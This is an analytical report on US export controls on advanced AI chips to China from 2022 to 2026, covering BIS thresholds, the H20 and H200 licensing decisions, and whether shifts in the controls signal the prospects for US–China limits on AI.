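# US chip export controls as a sign of the prospects for US–China limits on AI

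## What the chip controls are and why they are read as a sign of relations

US chip export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling advanced computing chips, or the machines that make them, to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the controls. It issued its first rules aimed at AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until it left office, and the second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened them. Chinese officials, American legislators and journalists treat these changes as a sign of the state of US–China relations. Some also treat them as a sign of whether the two governments could ever agree on limits to AI.

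### Why a few kinds of chip matter

Companies train and run large AI models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia dominates the market and competes with AMD, another American firm. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory closely. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours strict controls, argues that these three components will decide whether China closes the gap in computing power. It says Washington has little direct leverage over memory and packaging and should concentrate on the manufacture of the processors themselves. BIS has nonetheless controlled high-bandwidth memory since December 2024.

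Nvidia designs its chips, and foundries, chiefly in Taiwan, make them with machines that come largely from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The controls therefore cover the processors that train and run AI models and the equipment for making them. CSIS notes in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the first round already restricted both.

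Washington can restrict chips that never enter the United States because their makers depend on American tools and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment to produce it. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm in the world that used these to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS applied the same reasoning to advanced computing in 2022. In December 2024 it claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Washington has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking tools with its own, though differences remain.

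### How a control works

BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List. Its entry for AI chips relies on a measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, a step that largely makes up the computation in neural networks. The 2 is there because chipmakers conventionally count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and including it makes chips more comparable, since the same chip usually runs faster on shorter numbers. A chip that peaks at 300 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 16, or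 9,600.

A data-centre chip falls in the upper control category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, roughly its TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, buyers could replace large chips with many small ones wired together. A lower category covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is under 4,800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has analysed more than 900 products against these tests.

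Thresholds encourage chipmakers to redesign their chips to fall below them. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the speed at which its chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit then in force. BIS introduced TPP and performance density in 2023 partly to cover these chips.

The controls also depend on the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply these items to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever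 the firm is located.

A licence requirement allows the sales that officials approve, so its effect depends largely on the policy they use to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against stated conditions. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. It expected to receive about 100 more applications a year as a result, because exporters seldom apply when they expect a refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under either policy, BIS can still approve some applications or refuse them all.

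The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need licences to sell them goods that others might buy freely. In July 2025 the American design-software company Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university that BIS had listed a decade earlier. But because the list applies to named entities, a business can escape the restrictions when a listed company sells it. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

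### Who decides

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) change the rules without first consulting the public, so new controls can bind exporters within days. BIS justifies the controls on grounds of national security rather than the state of diplomatic relations. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including through AI.

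BIS acts with other parts of the government, which often lead. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State vote on the Entity List in a committee that Commerce chairs. Treasury has no vote, but the committee consults it as needed, according to BIS's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in a later rule that a majority can add a company, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. One department can therefore block a loosening that the other three want.

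Larger decisions may start in the White House. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the BIS rule followed more than five weeks later. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad, but stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which drew on CNN. A rule may therefore reflect the view of the officials who won an internal dispute rather than the considered position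 of the US government as a whole.

Congress mostly presses for tighter controls. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees urged the State and Commerce Departments to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, as Business Standard reported in *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). On 2 April members of both parties introduced a bill with the same aim, which FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes. Congress could also write BIS's rules into statute, which would make them much harder for a president to relax.

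The main dates, including China's and those of two diplomatic events, are these:

- 7 October 2022: first AI chip controls
- 17 October 2023: revised chip and tool controls
- 2 December 2024: high-bandwidth memory controls
- 13 January 2025: AI diffusion rule
- April 2025: H20 licence requirement
- 13 May 2025: non-enforcement of the AI diffusion rule
- August 2025: H20 approvals
- 9 October 2025: Chinese rare-earth controls
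- 8 December 2025: H200 announcement
- 15 January 2026: H200 rule
- September 2026: US–China incident channel
- 19 November 2026: remote-access rule; Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen

The H20 is a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The AI diffusion rule would have set licensing tiers for the whole world.

### What would count as an agreement on AI

Predictions about "an AI deal" are hard to score because the phrase can mean anything from a meeting to a treaty. Here, cooperative AI limits are commitments by both governments to restrict how advanced AI is developed or used. An agreement to keep talking does not qualify, but it may be a step toward such commitments, so a scale is more useful than a yes-or-no test.

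| Level | What the two governments do | US–China example |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Officials meet to discuss AI and promise at most to meet again | Geneva meeting, May 2024 |
| Information exchange | Each side undertakes to tell the other certain things | Incident channel for warnings of serious AI incidents, September 2026 |
| Shared principle | Both declare the same restriction, with no means of checking it | Statement of November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
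| Verified binding limit | Both accept a defined restriction, and each can check that the other keeps it | None |

A shared principle is the weakest form of cooperative limit, and a written restriction without verification would fall between it and a verified limit. A government can declare a principle quickly and without burdening its AI companies. A verified limit is much harder to reach because it requires deciding what to count, letting a rival inspect it, and giving something up.

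To place an event on the scale, we need the wording of what was agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported from Shenzhen that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails and had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. "Guardrails" might mean a shared principle or only a plan to discuss one.

### The simple reading

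On the simple reading, a tightening means that relations have worsened and an AI agreement has become less likely. A loosening means the reverse.

There are reasons to read chip controls as a sign of US–China relations. Diplomatic talks happen in private, while most changes to the controls are published with a date and a text. The controls also cost American firms sales, which makes them harder to dismiss than a friendly communiqué. Politicians themselves present them as messages. When BIS released the remote-access rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said that it "sends a message to the CCP", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Beijing saw hostility, and a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, as ChinaTechNews.com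 reported in *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero described a "spiral" of controls that China needs to stop, in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

A change in the chip controls is a sign of the prospects for US–China limits on AI only if its direction is clear, it reflects the state of relations, and relations drive agreements on AI.

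Whether the controls are tightening or loosening is less obvious than headlines suggest. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule restricted remote access and added licence requirements for five more countries, but also formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule. That repeal loosened the controls on paper, but BIS had never enforced the diffusion rule's tiers.

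Some good evidence links control moves to relations. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms, and it reportedly held back other controls during that year's tariff talks. These moves followed the course of bargaining, but domestic causes can produce the same kind of move. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the remote-access rule as the first policy response to a scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the scandal explains the timing, the rule is poor evidence of a new decline in relations.

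The step from relations to AI agreements looks weakest. Rivals sometimes limit a technology because they fear each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms-control treaties during the Cold War. Friendly leaders may see no need for limits, or may prefer to use their goodwill for deals on tariffs and soybeans. Good relations make meetings easier to arrange, so they probably matter more for talks and information exchange than for a verified binding limit, where each side's fear of falling behind is a major factor.

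Timing is a further difficulty. Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the thing of interest, from coincident ones, which change with it, and lagging ones, which change afterwards. Building permits, for instance, are a leading indicator of construction. Changes in chip controls would be most useful for forecasting AI agreements if they came first, but the design-software case looks more like a lagging indicator, because the loosening carried out a bargain the two sides had already struck. A coincident indicator would still help outsiders gauge relations they cannot observe directly, but it would give no advance warning.

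The Shenzhen summit is some evidence against treating chip controls as a leading indicator of US–China relations. Only days after a tightening of the controls, Trump and Xi made a show of warmth while their chip disputes stayed open, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to the Chinese account, they also promised more cooperation on AI, though the promise was modest. One episode cannot show that changes in the controls never precede changes in relations.

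An observer's conclusion can also depend on which date they use. Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, and BIS published the rule in January 2026. If a diplomatic meeting had taken place between those dates, an observer who dated the move by the rule's publication would have put cause and effect in the wrong order.

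## How to tell whether a rule change tightened or loosened the controls

An action tightens the controls if Chinese buyers can lawfully obtain less than they could the day before, and loosens them if they can obtain more. Determining which happened requires comparing the old law with the new, and then comparing the law with what BIS enforces and what suppliers ship. By the first comparison, the major rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 all tightened the controls, though Nvidia had a way around the October 2022 rule almost immediately. Two later actions, in May 2025 and May 2026, made headlines but barely changed what buyers in China could purchase.

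### Making the comparison

The rule text is the place to start, because a headline usually covers only the best-known part of a package. Four features of the text determine what a Chinese buyer can lawfully get:

- the product: which chips, memory or tools need a licence, and above what threshold
- the buyer: every company in China, named companies only, or Chinese-owned companies anywhere
- the place: which countries the goods can go to without a licence
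- the licensing policy: whether BIS presumes denial, presumes approval or judges each case on its merits

An observer can compare each feature of the rule before and after the change. If all the differences tighten the controls, or all loosen them, the change is easy to label. Often some tighten and others loosen, and then it is better to call the change mixed and say which part matters most to Chinese buyers.

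Comparing the controls before and after a rule change requires a date, and one rule can take effect on several. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought its controls on chipmaking tools into force on the 7th, its limits on Americans' support for advanced Chinese chipmaking on the 12th, and its chip controls on the 21st. A tightening that BIS announces well in advance can raise sales for a while, because buyers can stock up before it takes effect. When companies asked for more notice, BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

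BIS can tighten controls without issuing a rule, by telling a company in a letter that certain products now need a licence. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 for the A100 and H100, about six weeks before it published any thresholds, and again in April 2025 for the H20.

Comparing the law with practice is harder because much of the evidence is private. BIS can leave a rule unchanged and still change access to chips by approving more applications, leaving them undecided or pursuing fewer violators. One commenter on the October 2022 rule asked that any licensing figures BIS had to release show how many applications were pending, had received a notice of intent to deny, had been returned without action or had been approved with restrictive conditions. An observer would want the same breakdown, because an undecided application blocks a sale just as a refusal does. Without those figures, the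 next best evidence is suppliers' sales and the hardware that Chinese AI companies say they use.

### October 2022: a rule with two conditions

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, not counting traffic to ordinary working memory. It also needed a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by their bit length. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers as examples that score exactly 4,800. Officials probably set these thresholds with Nvidia's A100 in mind. The A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and scored 4,992.

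BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, but it judged applications case by case for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. The rule also required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers and widened the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Americans needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China even when they could not tell what the chips were for. Each of these changes reduced Chinese buyers' access or left it unchanged, so legally the rule tightened the controls. For the A100 and H100, it changed less than it appeared to, because Nvidia already needed licences under the August letter.

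BIS justified the rule, like its 2023 successor, by citing the danger of Chinese weapons development and surveillance. It also cited China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, and China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

A chip needed a licence only if both its computing power and the speed of its links to other chips met the rule's thresholds, so a designer could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. Nvidia lowered the link speed, which was the smaller sacrifice. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links and no loss of the computing power that the rule measured.

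Slower links hurt most when thousands of chips train one model together and must constantly share results, but engineers can work around part of the loss. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The rule therefore had a modest effect on Chinese AI developers in its first 13 months. It probably affected Chinese chip factories more, because they had no equivalent of the A800 to buy in place of restricted American tools.

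### October 2023: computing power alone

The October 2023 rule removed the condition on data exchange. From 17 November 2023, BIS tested data-centre chips by TPP and performance density, regardless of how fast they exchanged data. Any data-centre chip that had met both of the 2022 conditions had a TPP of at least 4,800, so it still needed a licence, and some other data-centre chips now needed one too. The rule therefore tightened the legal controls on data-centre chips, with no loosening to weigh against the new restrictions.

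Anyone can check a chip against these tests from its specifications. Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the 2 in the TPP formula, so only the bit length remains to multiply:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which a chip reaches only if it can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. BIS excludes this speedup, so using the higher speed would wrongly give the A100 a TPP of 9,984. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, but the choice of bit length makes almost no difference for these chips because halving it doubles the speed.

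Performance density also depends on the area of the processing silicon. This is about 826 square millimetres for the A100 and about 814 for the H20, H800 and H200, which share a design.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 tests | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
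| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips in place of one large restricted chip. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. Each would still need a licence, because its density would be 6.0, above the 5.92 threshold. Splitting the A100 into four would avoid the licence requirement, because each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and the density test applies only from 1,600. The customer would then have to buy and connect four times as many chips.

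Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside the new tests, and it narrowly does. The lower control category covers data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 misses the first range by 32 points of TPP. It misses the second because its modest computing power is spread over a large piece of silicon. Its density would have reached 3.2 if the same chip had occupied 740 square millimetres or less.

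Chipmakers could still get around the 2023 rule by redesigning a chip, but they had to give up much more total processing performance (TPP). The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP, whereas the A800 had all of the A100's. TPP overstates the loss, however, because it doesn't measure memory. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users. The rule therefore seriously tightened the controls on training large models but was a weaker barrier to running them.

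The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which BIS feared chips might reach China. BIS would presume approval for exports to most of these countries and denial for exports to countries under arms embargoes. The requirement now covered Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Companion measures restricted more chipmaking tools and added 13 entries to the Entity List, covering two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023).

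Some provisions that sound like loosenings only limited the tightening and gave Chinese buyers almost nothing new. A supplier could ship chips in the lower category to China after notifying BIS and waiting up to 25 days for an objection, but these chips had generally needed no licence before. The rule also exempted many chips for consumer products, but most consumer chips had fallen outside the 2022 conditions because they lacked fast links.

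### December 2024: the parts and tools for making chips

The December 2024 rules didn't change the tests for processors, but targeted China's ability to make its own, starting with high-bandwidth memory. BIS required a licence for memory stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a threshold that every stack then in production exceeded. For example, a 110-square-millimetre stack moving 800 gigabytes a second scores about 7.3. BIS used bandwidth density for the same reason it used density for processors. It applied a presumption of denial to Chinese companies, but a presumption of approval to plants in China owned by companies from countries outside the arms-embargoed group.

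In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that Chinese AI chips relied on imported memory and that controlling this memory would slow China's attempts to produce advanced AI chips at home. BIS connected that aim to military uses and to China's stated wish for an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

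The control applied only to memory sold on its own. If a manufacturer had already packaged the memory with a processor, BIS judged the whole package by the processor's TPP and performance density. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which contains high-bandwidth memory, while a Chinese company designing a competing chip could not import that memory without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The rule tightened controls on a component of AI chips without changing China's access to Nvidia's finished product.

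BIS also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Chinese factories had kept buying tools from plants outside the United States, so BIS wrote two more foreign direct product rules to cover those tools. One covers certain advanced tools going to China or another country under an arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of equipment, but only when a party to the transaction is a company BIS has marked for this purpose on the Entity List. BIS initially marked 16 companies.

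Both rules can apply to a foreign tool merely because it contains a chip, if the factory that made the chip used equipment based on American technology. BIS considered such equipment so common that it told exporters to treat the presence of any chip as a warning sign under the rule for marked companies. Formally, this gave the United States jurisdiction over most modern chipmaking tools, but BIS largely exempted shipments from a list of countries that could impose their own controls on the tools. The list included Japan and the Netherlands, where the largest foreign toolmakers are based, so China's access to those companies' tools still depended mainly on the Japanese and Dutch governments.

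The package added 140 entries to the Entity List. Such counts are a poor measure of how much a rule tightens the controls, because one corporate group can account for many entries and a small company counts as much as a large one. It is more useful to look at whether the new entries include factories that make advanced chips, and at what those factories can still buy. BIS targeted such factories, but it promised case-by-case review for marked companies where an uncontrolled foreign product could do the same job.

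The change again tightened the legal restrictions. Its practical effect is harder to establish because exporters had until 31 December to comply with the memory controls and most of the tool controls, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to take delivery. The machines they already owned also kept working.

### The AI diffusion rule and the decision to drop it

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 mostly concerned countries other than China. It was meant to build a secure environment for the spread of AI and advanced chips, according to *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025) described it, the rule gave each country in a large middle group an allocation of chips. BIS would presume approval of licences until exports to that country used up the allocation, and would refuse them afterwards. Eighteen allies and partners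 were exempt. BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries, whatever the quantity. About 120 countries faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

The rule also introduced controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The controls covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had released the weights publicly or the model was weaker than the best model with public weights.

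On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. A formal notice was still to come, and in the meantime the head of BIS told staff not to enforce the rule (Reed Smith, *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

A company in Shanghai that wanted an H100 faced the same presumption of denial on 14 May, after the Trump administration rescinded curbs on AI chip exports, as it had on 12 May. A reader who saw only the headline of AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* might have counted the change as a loosening towards China, but the article noted that Washington had already restricted exports to adversaries such as China and Russia. Ending the controls on model weights did loosen the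 rules for China on paper, but a developer that keeps its weights secret has little reason to ship them to a Chinese customer.

Even for the capped countries, whether the change loosened the controls depends on the baseline. Almost nothing changed from the day before, because exporters had not yet had to comply, but it was a large loosening compared with the position that would have applied from 15 May. Commentators who disagree about the direction of a move may be using different baselines. The day before is the better baseline for a record of control moves, because it does not require guessing whether BIS would have enforced a rule. The expected position can go in a separate note.

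China could still gain indirectly, because without caps data-centre companies in third countries could buy more chips and rent time on them to Chinese companies. BIS addressed this in a policy statement the same day. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the statement warned that exports to data-centre companies might need a licence if the chips would help train AI models for parties headquartered in China. The warning depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, so it is much easier to satisfy than a cap on the number of chips. On balance, the package probably left Chinese companies with more computing power to rent abroad than the diffusion rule would have.

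The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) stated that certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, had probably been developed or produced in violation of US controls. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of US export law, bars people from dealing in goods when they know that someone has violated the controls in connection with them. Anyone using the chips therefore risked enforcement action.

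BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated its controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). Its guidance warned only that using the chips "risks violating" them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS had published an updated press release by 16 May. The difference matters to a foreign company choosing a supplier, because the first wording describes a ban and the second a legal risk that the company must assess.

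The guidance made Huawei's chips riskier to use, especially for companies outside China that also depend on American technology. It created no new prohibition and took no American product away from Chinese buyers. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, read the whole package as focusing more narrowly on China's access. That reading fits the texts better than a general loosening does, because the administration relaxed its demands on third countries but kept the ban on direct sales of the best chips to China and added two warnings directed at Chinese AI.

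### The guidance of 31 May 2026

A year later, BIS stated that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain. But the requirement dated from November 2023, and trade lawyers described the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction.

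Exporters had good reason to doubt whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still enforce the requirement, because of where it sat in the regulations. In 2023 BIS had placed it in a section on buyers and uses. The diffusion rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to another section, as part of a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements, but it left the text in place. That part of the old requirement was therefore inside a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce.

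After the May 2025 announcement, a supplier still needed a licence to sell H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. BIS confirmed that only the requirements that were new in 2025 were on hold. On a broader reading of the announcement, the whole provision was on hold and the sale would have needed no licence. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, concluded that the original requirement remained in full force wherever the subsidiary operated.

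The guidance left the law as strict as before. Its practical effect depends on how many exporters had treated the enforcement pause as a wider relaxation of the controls. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) described confusion across the industry and advised companies that had done so to review their recent sales. BIS drew attention to its procedure for companies to report their own violations, which the firm thought might point to stricter enforcement. If many suppliers had been selling to Chinese subsidiaries without licences, the guidance reduced supply.

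BIS softened the immediate effect by telling genuine data-centre operators that, until further notice, they could keep using and servicing chips they already had. The guidance also did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that a foreign company owned. Chinese firms had already turned to data centres in South-East Asia for computing power they could not buy at home, so renting remained an important alternative until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

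Beijing's protest is still evidence about US–China relations, since officials chose to object in public. But recording the guidance as a new American restriction would count the same requirement twice, once in 2023 and again in 2026.

### The moves compared

The table shows whether each rule change legally tightened or loosened the controls for Chinese buyers, compared with the rules in force the day before. The confidence rating applies to the change's practical effect, which is always less certain than its legal direction.

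| Move | Legal direction | Practical effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Tightening | Modest for AI developers while the A800 and H800 remained on sale; probably larger for chip factories | Medium to high |
| October 2023 rule | Tightening | Ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800; left the much less powerful H20 | High |
| December 2024 rules | Tightening | Restricted memory and tools for Chinese chipmakers; no change for the H20 | Medium |
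| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Little change for direct sales; planned caps for third countries | Almost none, because BIS never enforced the caps | High |
| Decision to rescind it, May 2025 | Almost no change for direct sales | Probably more chips for Chinese companies to rent abroad than under the caps | Medium |
| Guidance on Huawei chips, May 2025 | No new prohibition; a stricter statement of existing law | Greater legal risk for users of Ascend chips, mainly outside China | Low to medium |
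| Guidance of 31 May 2026 | No change | Fewer sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, if suppliers had misread the 2025 pause | Low |

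## Why Washington loosened the controls on the H20 and H200 chips

Washington loosened its chip controls most clearly for two Nvidia products, the H20 in the summer of 2025 and the H200 in January 2026. The implications for relations with China depend on Washington's motives. If officials loosened the H20 restriction in exchange for rare earths, the decision shows that the two governments can make deals over chips. If officials wanted a share of Nvidia's revenue, it provides little evidence about China. If they hoped to keep Chinese developers on American chips at Huawei's expense, the loosening was a competitive move rather than a sign of goodwill.

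Officials' explanations for loosening the controls are a starting point, but officials often describe a decision differently once they have to defend it, so this section checks their accounts against the decision's dates and terms. An event that came after the decision cannot have caused it, and governments tend to attach conditions about the things they care about.

### The H20 from April to July 2025

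On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to NVIDIA (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that officials cited security, saying the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that they said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had committed to buy. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

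The restriction came during a tariff war, and American and Chinese officials tried to ease tensions at talks in Geneva in May and London in June. After London, Washington said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether advanced chips were part of the exchange. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Bessent replied, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was doing the opposite. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler also told Congress in June that BIS did not impose controls to gain leverage in trade talks.

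Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, as Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. The next day three senior officials explained the reversal:

- Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". He also said that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, so refusing to sell the H20 would only hurt Nvidia.
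- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," as Malay Mail (2025) reported. On CNBC he added that the United States was selling China its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to *Lutnick outlines US trade strategy on China chips, steel tariffs* (2025).
- David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the decision was part of the overall trade negotiation and described the H20 as "a heavily deprecated chip".

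Bessent's account in July is hard to reconcile with his denial in June. Officials' descriptions of the chip changed too. In June Bessent called it "very upper-end", though not the best, and in August Trump called it "obsolete". In a letter dated 27 July (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, contrasted Bessent's and Lutnick's July explanations with Kessler's testimony and with the administration's claim in April that the chip was a security danger. They argued that the administration had misled Congress in either April or July.

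BIS may also have sincerely thought the chip was dangerous in April, only for the president to overrule it. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks themselves cited a New York Times report that Trump had made up his mind by the end of his hour with Huang. If so, Kessler's testimony would have been honest, and Bessent's "negotiating chip" would have been partly an explanation after the fact. Bessent had reasons to shade the truth both times, since an admission in June would have angered Congress, and in July a planned bargain sounded better than a change of mind.

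### The 15 per cent arrangement

On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). The arrangement covered the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Trump said that when Huang asked him to ease the restriction, he answered, "I want you to pay us as a country something." He first asked for 20 per cent, and Huang negotiated him down to 15, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025).

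Bessent credited Trump with the idea and said the money could help pay down the national debt (Bloomberg Law, *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China*, 2025). He also called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries (Fortune, 2025).

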